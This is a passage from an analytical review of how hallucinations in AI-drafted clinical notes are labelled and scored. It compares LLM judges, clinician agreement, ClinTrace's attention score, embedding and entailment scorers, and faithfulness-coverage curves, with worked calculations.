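| Marked as hallucinated by GPT-5 / clinician 1 / clinician 2 | 22 / 32 / 28 | 14 / 12 / 6 | 4 / 3 / 2 |
| F1 on supported sentences, GPT-5 and clinicians | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| F1 on supported sentences, between clinicians | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| F1 on hallucinated sentences, GPT-5 and clinicians | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
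| F1 on hallucinated sentences, between clinicians | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The GPT-5 figures are averages over the two clinicians. The counts for clinician 1 on ACI-Bench show how the same labels can produce both a very high F1 and a mediocre one. GPT-5 and this clinician both called 427 sentences supported and both called 16 hallucinated. They disagreed on 22, of which the clinician alone marked 16 as hallucinated and GPT-5 alone marked six. Hence

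F1 on supported sentences = 2 × 427 / (443 + 433) = 0.97

F1 on hallucinated sentences = 2 × 16 / (22 + 32) = 0.59.

Both calculations count the same 22 disagreements, which are few compared with the 427 sentences that both labellers called supported, but more than the 16 that both called hallucinated. A labeller who called every sentence supported would miss all 32 of this clinician's hallucinations and still score 0.96 on the supported class, so the 0.97 is almost no evidence that GPT-5 can find hallucinations. In a further test on a sample with more difficult sentences, Bedi and colleagues got 0.94 to 0.96, but these scores were also for the supported class.

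Disagreement between the clinicians partly explains GPT-5's low figures on hallucinated sentences. On MIMIC-BHC, one clinician marked 12 sentences as hallucinated and the other marked six, with only four in common, so they agreed with each other slightly less than GPT-5 agreed with them. On ACI-Bench, the clinicians largely agreed, but GPT-5 caught only about half of the sentences each of them marked. The radiology sample contains too few hallucinations to support any conclusion.

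Some sentences may be hard to label. In CARE's heart failure note, GPT-5 rejected the line about monitoring blood pressure but accepted a very similar line saying that the patient will be monitored for changes in his condition and will report any concerns. The mention of blood pressure may explain the difference, but a clinician could reasonably give both lines the same label.

Agreement looks better when measured by document. GPT-5 and one clinician agreed about whether the draft contained any hallucination for 39 of the 46 documents. GPT-5 agreed with the other clinician on 37, and the clinicians agreed with each other on 38. This measure is relevant because CARE's target risk concerns whole documents. However, two people can agree that a draft contains a hallucination while pointing to different sentences.

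Two sets of labels can also give similar overall rates while disagreeing on individual sentences. In the ACI-Bench sample, faithfulness is 95.3% by GPT-5's labels and 93.1% and 94.0% by the clinicians' labels. That may be close enough for comparing two drafting models, but testing a system that withholds sentences requires correct labels on individual sentences, because each flag is scored against the label for that sentence. Label errors also affect any threshold that researchers calibrate on those labels.

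### Checking claims against the whole record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits clinical text into short propositions and checks each one against the patient's electronic record. Its test set has 13,070 statements from the hospital courses of 100 patients, and at least three clinicians labelled each statement (Open Source For You, *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*).

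The preprint reported 92.7% agreement with the clinicians' adjudicated labels. The 2026 follow-up, which is the journal version of the same work, reported 93.2% for the best configuration (95% confidence interval 92.3 to 94.0). The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The journal version is in the first issue of the 2026 volume, but PhysioNet, which hosts the dataset, dates it to December 2025.

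The 93.2% is VeriFact's agreement with a label that several clinicians helped to settle, while the 88.5% is the agreement between individual clinicians, each of whom makes some mistakes, so the higher figure doesn't show that VeriFact is more reliable than a clinician. If two clinicians each matched the settled label 94% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other on a yes-or-no label only about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887). VeriFact may therefore be about as reliable as one clinician, which would still be useful.

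Raw agreement has the same weakness as F1 on supported sentences. In CARE's ACI-Bench sample, a labeller who called every sentence supported would agree with clinician 1 on 93.1% of them. VeriFact's 93.2% agreement is more impressive if many of its statements lacked support, and agreement on those statements alone would be more informative.

VeriFact also uses a larger source than a scribe's transcript, and that changes which statements count as supported. If a visit note mentions an old heart attack that nobody brought up in the consultation, the patient's record may support it even though the transcript does not. A larger source also contains more old mistakes, and an error that clinicians copy from note to note can look well supported. In the hospital admissions of Priv-DS, Bedi and colleagues found that 19.9% of source sentences repeat earlier text from the same admission.

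### How the reviewing instruction changes the count

Reviewers also differ in how certain or important an error must be before they count it. Fox and colleagues measured this on 115 of their 565 scribe notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors. They had Claude Opus 5 review every candidate under two instructions, with the same evidence and settings.

The strict instruction told the model to reject an alleged error when uncertain or when there was any defensible reason to do so, such as paraphrase, documentation convention, justified clinical inference or lack of clinical importance. The lenient instruction told the model to uphold any alleged error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. "Strict" refers to the standard for upholding an alleged error, so the strict instruction favoured the notes.

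| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, Claude upheld 902 candidate errors that it had rejected under the strict one, and it still upheld all 121 that it had upheld before. Changing the model family had a smaller but still large effect. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 upheld nearly twice as many candidates as Claude and found errors in about twice as many notes. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude changed the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point.

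The strict panel's decisions over the whole study also varied with the kind of error. It upheld 32.2% of the alleged errors in doses or measured values and 24.6% of the alleged fabrications, but only 4.5% of the complaints that a note recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge how firmly the doctor meant something. In the 115-note sample, the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

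A plain faithfulness figure would probably change less than this. The candidates came from the study's search for errors, so the sample left out most of the correct sentences in the notes. The two instructions also differ on how important an error has to be, which is separate from whether the source supports the statement.

Clinicians' judgments do not provide a simple way to choose between the instructions. In blind checks, two clinicians saw 13 candidates that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Their judgments were therefore closer to the lenient instruction. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw overall, so they may have tended to agree with whatever had been flagged.

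Two studies by Bergman and colleagues (2026), both cited by Fox and colleagues, suggest further problems with relying on clinicians' judgments. In one, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the other, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Clinicians may accept most errors pointed out to them but find few on their own, so a human label depends partly on whether the labeller was first shown a suggested error.

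### What to ask of a published faithfulness figure

The labeller's exact instructions are the most useful thing to ask for. They should specify whether to judge whole sentences or individual claims, and how to treat partial support, inferences and stock phrases. Descriptions such as "labelled by an AI judge" or "labelled by clinicians" omit these details. The reader also needs to know which sources the labeller could consult, since the full record may support a statement that a transcript does not.

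A reader should then ask how many sentences were marked as hallucinated, and how often the labeller and clinicians agreed on them. Raw counts are best because anyone can recalculate the other measures from them. Bedi and colleagues publish theirs, which show that GPT-5 marked only 40 of the 772 sentences in their check as hallucinated. With so few, a handful of different decisions would noticeably change the agreement figures.

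Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. If the same labels measure a draft's faithfulness before and after withholding, an overly strict labelling rule lowers both figures, and the improvement can be real even if neither figure is right. The comparison becomes unreliable when the labeller and the support score make the same mistakes, because a fabricated sentence with a high score and a "supported" label stays in the draft and counts as a success.

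## Scoring each statement for support

Labels show which statements in a test set lack support. A system in daily use has no labels, so it needs a score that it can compute for each statement in a new draft. The score matters for its order, which should rank unsupported statements below supported ones.

The usual measure of that ordering is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one supported and one unsupported statement at random. The AUROC is the probability that the supported one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

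AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the telephone note, the false chest examination scored 0.20, below all four supported lines, so the AUROC is 1. If it had scored 0.60, it would have ranked above the blood pressure check, which scored 0.40. Three of the four pairs would then be in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75.

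When hallucinations are rare, clinicians can waste a lot of time checking supported sentences even if the score has a high AUROC. In CARE's heart failure note, the two unsupported sentences score 0.10 and 0.50. Of the 31 supported sentences, 27 score 1.00, two score 0.50, one scores 0.10 and one scores 0.00. The AUROC is 0.93, but any threshold that catches both unsupported sentences also flags at least four supported ones.

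### How ClinTrace turns attention into a score

ClinTrace takes its score from the drafting model's own computations. *Cite-While-You-Generate* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the ClinTrace paper, used these computations to cite sources. The later version also uses them to decide which sentences to withhold.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it assigns attention weights to all the earlier tokens, including the source, the instructions and its own output so far. The model has many layers, each with several attention heads, and each head's weights add up to one. ClinTrace is based on the idea that attention should be concentrated on a particular source passage when the model draws a sentence from that passage, but not when the model invents a sentence.

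The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the source into sentences s₁, s₂, … and record which tokens belong to each.
2. As the model writes token t, average its attention to each source token k over all L layers and H heads: ā_t(k) = (1/LH) Σ_ℓ Σ_h A_t^(ℓ,h)(k).
3. Add up the averages within each source sentence: m_t(i) = Σ ā_t(k), over all tokens k in sᵢ.
4. Take the largest of these sums as the token's score: g_t = maxᵢ m_t(i).
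5. Combine the token scores across the generated sentence. If the rule is a simple mean over its n tokens, the sentence's score is φ = (1/n) Σ g_t.

Suppose the model is writing "losartan" in the telephone note. The doctor's sentence about changing the tablets might receive 3.1% of the attention in total, and the next highest sentence 0.9%. The token's score is then 0.031. Scores this small are normal, because the rest of the attention goes to other sentences, the instructions and the draft.

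The method needs no training and no second model, but two of its steps can skew the scores. Adding up attention within each source sentence favours long sentences, because more tokens can collect more weight. A patient's one-word "yes" can fully support a line in the note and still receive very little attention. Taking the maximum can also give a low score to a statement that correctly combines three parts of a conversation, because its attention may be divided among them.

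More fundamentally, attention measures which text the model drew on, and the model can still misstate that text. For example, it may write "No allergy to penicillin" while attending strongly to the sentence in which the patient reports that allergy. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, use a similar attention score for clinical summaries and acknowledge this limit. They therefore add an entailment check, in which a language model judges whether the source implies the generated sentence.

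### The PCOS example

One of ClinTrace's published examples starts from an online consultation. The patient reports weight gain, confirms infertility and warts, and shares a picture of the skin. The doctor diagnoses acanthosis nigricans, a condition that causes dark, thickened patches of skin. Qwen3-8B wrote a four-sentence summary:

| Content of the sentence | Score φ | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|
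| The patient reports weight gain and infertility | 0.027 | Supported |
| The doctor notes a melanocytic naevus (a mole) and warts | 0.023 | Partially supported |
| Acanthosis nigricans, associated with insulin resistance | 0.020 | Partially supported |
| Often linked to PCOS, which may explain the infertility | 0.016 | Unsupported |

PCOS is polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that can cause infertility. Nobody mentioned it in the consultation. The suggestion is more dangerous because it is medically plausible, so a clinician might accept it and order hormone tests. The scores rank the sentences in this summary correctly by support. A threshold of 0.018 would withhold only the PCOS sentence, and one of 0.023 would keep only the fully supported sentence.

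But the scores also fall with each sentence, so a rule that withheld sentences from the end of the summary would do equally well. The same is true of the paper's other dialogue example, where the scores fall from 0.025 to 0.015 and the last sentence is again the fabricated one.

The scores separate statements less clearly in the radiology examples. In one, the effusion sentence discussed earlier and the sentence after it, which correctly described the heart and mediastinum (the central part of the chest) as unchanged, both scored 0.022. No threshold can separate them when scores are given to three decimal places. Both radiology summaries also begin with the heading "IMPRESSION:", which the judge labelled unsupported. It scored 0.034 in one summary and 0.035 in the other, among the highest scores in the examples. Yan and colleagues attribute these high scores to attention on the instructions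 and call the label a limitation of the judge. A harmless heading labelled this way lowers the AUROC whenever it ranks above supported content.

### Position in the text

Some of the fall in scores would happen even if every sentence were equally well supported. As the draft grows, the model has more of its own words to attend to. Suppose the source has 200 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over everything before the current token. When it writes token t, the source receives a share of

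200 / (200 + t − 1).

That is 100% for the first token and 67% for the 101st. The total for each source sentence shrinks in the same proportion, so the ClinTrace score would drop by a third with no change in support. In the PCOS example it dropped by 41%. Real attention is far from even, and instructions and images also take up space, so this calculation shows only that dilution could be large, not how much of the 41% it accounts for.

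Piya and Beheshti's score, AURA, has the same problem. For each token, it is the share of all attention that goes to the source,

AURA = attention to source tokens / attention to all tokens,

averaged over the heads and then over the tokens of the sentence. Because it uses the whole source and not only the best sentence, it doesn't penalise synthesis, but under even attention it falls exactly as in the formula above.

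This is more than a nuisance if errors are more common in some parts of a summary than in others, which may be the case. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that unsupported content concentrates at the end of long summaries. One possible reason is that summaries put the most important material first and weaker material last. Another is that models increasingly attend to their own output as they write. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of long news articles with human-written ones and concluded that the nature of summarisation can't fully explain the pattern.

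If later sentences are more often wrong, any score that falls with position will get a respectable AUROC, even if it carries no other information. The obvious control is a baseline that scores each sentence by its position alone, which takes almost no computation. Yan and colleagues note the decline in accuracy and connect it to attention dilution, but they don't report this baseline. Without it, we can't tell how much of ClinTrace's ranking comes from evidence in the source.

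### How well the attention score ranks sentences

The main comparison is with embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The support score is the similarity between the generated sentence's list and the lists of the source sentences closest to it.

| Drafting model | AUROC, attention | AUROC, embedding similarity |
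|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medically tuned) | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 0.586 | 0.697 |

The two methods are tied with HuatuoGPT. Their AUROCs differ by 0.003, well within the margin of error of about ±0.02 that a standard approximation gives each AUROC for a sample of 3,000 sentences. Embedding similarity is clearly better with Qwen3-8B. Attention therefore never beats a simple baseline by a meaningful amount, but with HuatuoGPT it is good enough for withholding to improve the remaining text.

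Results also depend on how the system combines the token scores. A single invented dose barely changes the mean score of a 20-token sentence. Using the lowest token score instead would catch the dose, but it would also flag a sentence for a comma generated with little attention to the source. The choice makes a large difference for Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC is 0.518 with the mean, close to chance, compared with 0.586 in the main results. The PCOS example uses the mean, so it is much more useful as an illustration of how the score is meant to work than as evidence of how it usually performs on that model.

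### Is medical tuning the reason?

Yan and colleagues attribute the better result with HuatuoGPT to its medical tuning. This is a reasonable guess, since a model that has learned medical language might connect a summary more precisely to the record. But they compared only two models, which differ in more than tuning.

The models have different bases. FreedomIntelligence's *HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B*, the developers' description of the model, gives its base as Qwen2-7B with the LLaVA-v1.5 architecture, which accepts images. The ClinTrace paper describes a Qwen2.5-VL architecture instead, so the study may have used another release. The comparison model belongs to Qwen3, a later generation than either. The medical tuning also had a different purpose. *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (2024) reports that training on PubMedVision, a collection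 of medical images with text, improved answers to questions about medical images. Reading images better does not necessarily make a model's attention a better guide to whether a text summary is faithful.

The embedding results give another reason for doubt. Embedding similarity uses nothing from inside the drafting model, yet its AUROC was also higher on HuatuoGPT's summaries (0.764) than on Qwen3-8B's (0.697). HuatuoGPT's unsupported sentences were apparently easier to detect from the text alone, which may explain some of the attention score's improvement from 0.586 to 0.767. Headings could also contribute, because if HuatuoGPT writes "IMPRESSION:" less often than Qwen3-8B does, that alone would raise the AUROC on its summaries.

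A fair test of medical tuning would compare the attention scores of one base model with and without it, on the same task. *MedHal* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for a different skill, detecting medical hallucinations when prompted. Llama-3-8B scored an F1 of 0.70. Training on MedHal's own examples raised the F1 of OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama-3-8B, by 0.26, to 0.67, so it must have started at about 0.41. General medical tuning was therefore associated with much worse detection, while training on the detection task itself helped both models. Attention may behave differently from prompted answers, but this result is a good reason not to assume that a medical model's attention scores will be better.

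### Citing the source

The same attention weights can show a clinician where a sentence came from. *Cite-While-You-Generate* matches each generated token to a source sentence by finding the three source tokens that received the most attention and picking the sentence that most of them belong to. It then cites every source sentence matched to at least 16% of the tokens in the generated sentence, which means at least four tokens for a 20-token sentence.

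Without the vote, when the method used only the single most-attended source token, its F1 against the reference citations fell to about 12 out of 100. Language models often put heavy attention on a few uninformative tokens, such as the first one, which may explain the drop.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 256 text-only dialogues and radiology reports, using citations chosen by an AI judge as the reference. Exact match is the percentage of sentences for which the method cited exactly the same source sentences as the judge.

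| Drafting model | Citation method | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attention | 76.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Embedding similarity | 72.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Model writes its own citations | 40.1 | 27.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Attention | 62.3 | 23.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Embedding similarity | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Model writes its own citations | 42.6 | 23.5 |

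On Qwen2.5-VL, attention has the highest F1 and by far the most exact matches. On LLaVA-NeXT, embedding similarity has a slightly higher F1 than attention, and the model's own citations produce about as many exact matches as attention does. The team used the test results to choose the best settings for the attention and embedding methods, so the figures for those methods are probably somewhat optimistic.

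For images, the method adds up each summary sentence's attention to the image and cites the image for the sentence with the highest total. It can also replace the image with a one-sentence caption and treat the caption as source text. On Qwen2.5-VL, the text and image citations were exactly right for 34.9% of sentences with the caption, 26.5% with the raw image and 8.5% with embeddings.

Citation is probably the more convincing use of attention. A reviewer checking a doubtful sentence can go straight to the relevant lines, even if the ranking is wrong. Still, a citation isn't evidence of support. The PCOS sentence would probably link to the exchange about infertility that led to the fabrication.

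### Votes from a second model

In CARE, a separate language model, GPT-5-mini, reads the source and labels each sentence of the draft supported, partial or unsupported. CARE makes the request five times, and the labels can differ because the model's output is partly random. A sentence's support score is the average of its five labels, with supported counting as 1, partial as 0.5 and unsupported as 0. For example, three supported labels and two partial labels give (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8.

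The score can take only 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and most sentences score 0 or 1. All five votes agree on 84% to 90% of sentences, depending on the dataset. For those sentences, one vote would have given the same score as five. The extra votes help with doubtful sentences, although averaging them loses some information. A score of 0.50 can mean that the judge consistently voted for partial support, or that its votes were inconsistent, with two for supported, two for unsupported and one for partial.

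A model's votes can all agree and still be wrong. In the ACI-Bench sample that clinicians labelled, GPT-5 accepted 19 sentences that clinicians had marked as hallucinated, and GPT-5-mini gave seven of these the maximum score of 1.00. No threshold below 1.00 would flag those seven, and sampling the same model more times probably wouldn't help.

A judge's main advantage over attention or embeddings is that it can compare meanings. "Allergic to penicillin" and "no allergy to penicillin" have nearly the same words and may have similar embeddings, but a competent judge will detect the contradiction. The judge's instructions can also define what counts as support in a particular kind of document, which an attention score cannot take into account.

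### Smaller scoring models and repeated drafts

Before large language models became cheap enough to use as judges, researchers mostly relied on small entailment models, which estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. These models are usually trained on pairs of short sentences, but a line in a visit note may depend on a question, a mumbled answer and a correction several turns later, none of which implies the line by itself.

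AlignScore is a more general version, trained on several language tasks to estimate whether a passage supports a claim. On SummaC, a benchmark of news article summaries, its larger model had an average AUROC of 0.886 and its smaller one 0.874, according to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024). QuestEval, which checks summaries by generating questions and comparing the answers, reached 0.725.

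SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, checks statements without consulting a source. It has the model write several responses to the same prompt and checks whether each statement agrees with the other responses. The assumption is that the responses will agree on facts the model has learned but differ on details it makes up. In 2024, Serena Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to radiology in RadFlag, which compares the statements in a generated report with other reports generated from the same image.

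Comparing repeated drafts makes sense when there is no convenient source to check a statement against, as with an X-ray that has no written findings. A visit note can be checked against the transcript. Repeated drafts would also share the model's habitual errors. A model that tends to add "patient understands and agrees with the plan" will add it to most of its drafts, so the phrase will look reliable.

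### How many sentences each scorer has to flag

The fairest practical way to compare scorers is by how much a clinician must check to get the same protection. Bedi and colleagues set each scorer's threshold separately to meet a 15% target risk. A scorer that ranks sentences well can meet that target with a few flags, while a poor one has to flag almost everything.

| Scorer | ACI-Bench | MIMIC-BHC | MIMIC-CXR | Priv-DS | SumPubMed |
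|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, five votes | 13.7% | 13.5% | 24.4% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 17.4% | 14.5% | – | – | – |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 48.3% | 61.2% | 40.2% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| AlignScore, smaller version | 66.3% | 58.7% | 34.9% | 76.8% | 20.2% |
| Embedding similarity (BERT) | 86.0% | 84.8% | 44.1% | 94.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B as judge, run locally | 100% | 100% | – | – | – |

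The figures are the percentage of summary sentences flagged, and a dash means the team did not test that combination. All the scorers beat the target or came within a percentage point of it.

Random flagging is a useful baseline because flagging 60% of sentences at random would catch about 60% of the hallucinations. On ACI-Bench, the entailment model caught 86.9% of hallucinations, about as many as GPT-5-mini, but flagged more than three times as many sentences. Embedding similarity was hardly better than chance there, flagging 86.0% of sentences to catch 89.6% of hallucinations. On Priv-DS, it flagged 94.9% of sentences and caught 95.0% of hallucinations.

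That seems to contradict ClinTrace, where embedding similarity did as well as attention or better, probably because the two papers used different embeddings. *Cite-While-You-Generate* used Sentence-BERT, which was trained to place similar sentences close together. CARE's experiments used a standard BERT model without that training, and its raw output is a poor measure of similarity, so the 86% should not count against embeddings in general. The difference in embeddings also means that the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Since CARE's comparison doesn't include an attention score, it is unknown how ClinTrace's method would compare with judge votes on the same drafts.

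AlignScore's results show that a strong benchmark score guarantees little. The smaller version scored 0.874 on news summaries but had to flag two-thirds of the sentences in ACI-Bench notes. It did far better on SumPubMed, where the source and summary are both formal written prose, than on conversations.

Qwen3.5-4B's 100% flag rate may come from the scoring method. If a judge gives the top score of 1.00 to hallucinations in too many documents, the only threshold that meets the target is 1.00, which flags every sentence and so doesn't help the clinician. This can happen even if the judge ranks most sentences sensibly.

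On MIMIC-CXR, the comparison understates GPT-5-mini's advantage. GPT-5-mini left an unflagged hallucination in 5.7% of documents, compared with 13.6% to 15.0% for the entailment, AlignScore and embedding scorers. It caught 83% of hallucinations, compared with 53% to 60% for the others. GPT-5-mini has only 11 possible scores, so many sentences tie, and the threshold probably couldn't move closer to the allowed risk without exceeding it.

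GPT-5-mini has an unfair advantage because GPT-5 wrote the labels and the two models may make the same mistakes. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of its efficiency. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from a different company, also needed only 17.4% and 14.5%, far less than the entailment model. So most of the gap between large judges and small scoring models on these two datasets is probably real, though the small difference between GPT-5-mini and Gemini may not be.

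The drafting model matters as much as the scorer. All the figures in the table are for drafts by Llama-3.3-70B. To reach the same target on ACI-Bench, GPT-5-mini had to flag 37.8% of sentences when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the notes and 62.0% when GPT-5 wrote them. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported. A hospital that switches to a newer drafting model can't assume that its reviewers will still see four flags per note.

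### Cost and privacy

Judge votes are cheap for ordinary notes. Scoring the support of every sentence with GPT-5-mini costs about $0.008 for an ACI-Bench note and $0.07 for an entire hospital admission in Priv-DS. The full CARE system also scores every source sentence to find omissions, which brings the total cost, including drafting, to about $0.03 per ACI-Bench note and $0.87 per Priv-DS admission. Judging with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead costs five times as much.

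The entailment model, AlignScore, BERT and Qwen3.5-4B have no fee per document because they run on the hospital's own hardware, but the extra flags take up clinicians' time. On ACI-Bench, the entailment model flags 13.0 sentences per note and GPT-5-mini flags 3.7. If each check takes ten seconds, clinicians spend about a minute and a half more on each note with the entailment model. That time is worth far more than the cent the hospital saves by not using GPT-5-mini.

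Privacy is a better reason to choose a local scorer. Text that never leaves the hospital can't leak from an outside company's servers, and some institutions don't allow it to leave. But a hospital can use an outside model and still keep control of its data. Bedi and colleagues ran the commercial models on hospital records in a protected Microsoft Azure environment that doesn't keep the text or use it for training.

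ClinTrace can also keep everything on site, and it doesn't send the record to a second model. But the hospital or its supplier must be able to read the drafting model's attention weights. Commercial interfaces generally don't provide these, so the drafts have to come from a model with downloadable weights. Saving the attention weights also takes extra memory and rules out some of the faster ways of computing attention.

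Bedi and colleagues advise hospitals to list the scorers that meet their privacy and cost limits, calibrate each on local documents, and choose the one that needs the fewest flags. Their list has a large gap between a 4-billion-parameter local judge and the big commercial ones. Llama-3.3-70B has downloadable weights, so a hospital could run it locally as a judge, but Bedi and colleagues did not test it in that role.

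## How faithfulness rises as coverage falls

The AUROC averages over all pairs of supported and unsupported statements, so it doesn't show how faithful the remaining 80% of drafts are when a hospital withholds the weakest 20%. A plot of faithfulness against coverage shows this for every possible threshold.

### Drawing the curve

Take N labelled statements and sort them from the highest support score to the lowest. Let yᵢ be 1 if the statement in position i is supported and 0 if it isn't. For coverage c, keep the top k = cN statements. Faithfulness is then

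F(c) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k) / k.

F(1) is the baseline, the faithfulness of the drafts with nothing withheld.

A random score keeps a random sample of statements, so on average F(c) stays at F(1) however much the system withholds. A perfect score withholds every unsupported statement before it touches a supported one, which gives

F(c) = min(1, F(1)/c).

This curve reaches 100% when coverage has fallen to F(1), and any further withholding removes only supported statements. The worst possible score removes supported statements first, which gives a faithfulness of max(0, 1 − (1 − F(1))/c) at coverage c, so a curve can fall below the baseline.

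In the telephone note, the false line about a chest examination has the lowest score, so withholding it raises faithfulness from 80% to 100%. If that line had scored 0.60, as in the earlier AUROC example, the system would first withhold the correct line about the blood pressure check, and faithfulness would drop to 75%. Withholding one line can therefore make a note less faithful even when the AUROC is respectable.

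The curve depends only on how the scores rank the statements. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure the gap between a real curve and the perfect one and break it down by source of error. They find that rescaling scores to match real probabilities does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes the ranking. Converting ClinTrace's scores, which are around 0.02, into percentages might make them easier to read, but it would not make withholding more effective.

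A system also needs a usable score to produce a curve of faithfulness against coverage. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports an attempt to do without such a score by putting a confidence threshold of 10, 50 or 90 in the prompts of two open models writing short biographies. The three settings gave nearly the same results, with no consistent trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

### The area under the curve

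Much of the literature plots the same information upside down, as a risk–coverage curve, where risk is 1 − F(c). Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AURC), and a smaller area is better. With no tied scores, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the area as

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where Rᵢ is the share of unsupported statements among the i highest-scoring ones. For the telephone note, the five values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, so the area is 0.04. If the chest examination moves up one place, the fourth value becomes 0.25 and the area 0.09. A random score would average 0.2, the note's overall error rate.

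The area under the risk-coverage curve is convenient for comparing scorers, but it weights errors very unequally. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises it for counting high-confidence failures too heavily. In a five-line note with one unsupported line, that line adds (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.46 to the area if it is ranked most confident, but only 0.04 if it is ranked least confident. Nearly half of the 0.46 comes from the case where the system keeps only one line, which no hospital would want. For clinical drafts, a few points on the curve at realistic coverage are more useful than the area.

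### What each ClinTrace cut removes

Yan and colleagues varied the threshold over 3,000 sentences written by HuatuoGPT. Faithfulness was 61.7% when all sentences were kept, 72.6% at 80% coverage, 76.8% at 60% and 80.4% at 40%.

They don't say what the withheld sentences contained, but simple subtraction gives a good estimate. At 80% coverage, the system keeps 2,400 sentences, of which 72.6%, or 1,742, are supported. There were 1,850 supported sentences to begin with, so the 600 withheld sentences must include 108 supported ones, or 18%. The same calculation for the other points gives this table:

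| Sentences, ranked by score | Supported | Unsupported | Share supported | Supported sentences withheld per unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 600 | 108 | 492 | 18% | 0.2 |
| Next 600 | 360 | 240 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Next 600 | 417 | 183 | 70% | 2.3 |
| Highest 1,200 | 965 | 235 | 80% | – |

"Unsupported" here includes partly supported sentences, as in the ClinTrace labels. The counts are also consistent with the published AUROC. Random order within each of the four groups would give an AUROC of about 0.75, slightly below the 0.767 that Yan and colleagues report.

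Withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest ClinTrace scores removes 43% of the unsupported sentences, while random withholding would remove 20%. A score that ranked sentences perfectly would reach 77.1% faithfulness at this coverage, so ClinTrace achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. The 20 lowest-scoring sentences were all unfaithful.

Reviewing the next 600 sentences is much less productive because 60% of them are supported, almost the same share as in the drafts as a whole. A clinician checking them would find problems about as often as by checking sentences from the drafts at random. Withholding them still raises faithfulness, but only because the remaining sentences are better supported. By 40% coverage, the system has withheld 80% of the unsupported sentences and 48% of the supported ones.

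Even after the effective first cut, 658 of the 2,400 retained sentences (27%) are not fully supported. Yan and colleagues suggest displaying retained sentences normally. They are right that these sentences are substantially more reliable than the raw output, but a reader who assumed that unmarked sentences had been checked and were fully supported would be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

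Label errors may make the best sentences look worse than they are. If the AI judge randomly mislabeled 10% of supported sentences and 10% of unsupported ones, a group that is truly 88% supported would appear to be 80.4% supported (0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.804), which is the figure for the top 1,200 sentences. Some of the remaining gap at low coverage could therefore come from the judge, and improving the score would not close that part.

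### One curve for two kinds of document

The curve combines the 3,000 sentences from online consultations and radiology reports. This could make the score look better than it would to a clinician reading one draft.

ClinTrace scores probably differ between the radiology and dialogue sources for reasons unrelated to support. The model's attention is split among few sentences in a short findings section, so each may receive more. In the four published examples, all from Qwen3-8B, radiology sentences score 0.021 to 0.035 and dialogue sentences 0.015 to 0.027. If dialogue summaries are also less faithful, a low score partly indicates which kind of document a sentence came from.

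A hypothetical example shows how much pooling the two datasets could affect the result. Suppose half of the sentences come from radiology, where 80% are supported, and half from dialogues, where 43.4% are supported, which gives the same overall baseline of 61.7%. If every radiology sentence scored higher than every dialogue sentence, but the order within each group were random, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% would still raise faithfulness by 4.6 points, to 66.3%, even though the scores would not help separate supported from unsupported sentences within a draft. Separate curves for the two datasets would show whether differences between them account for any of HuatuoGPT's 10.9-point gain.

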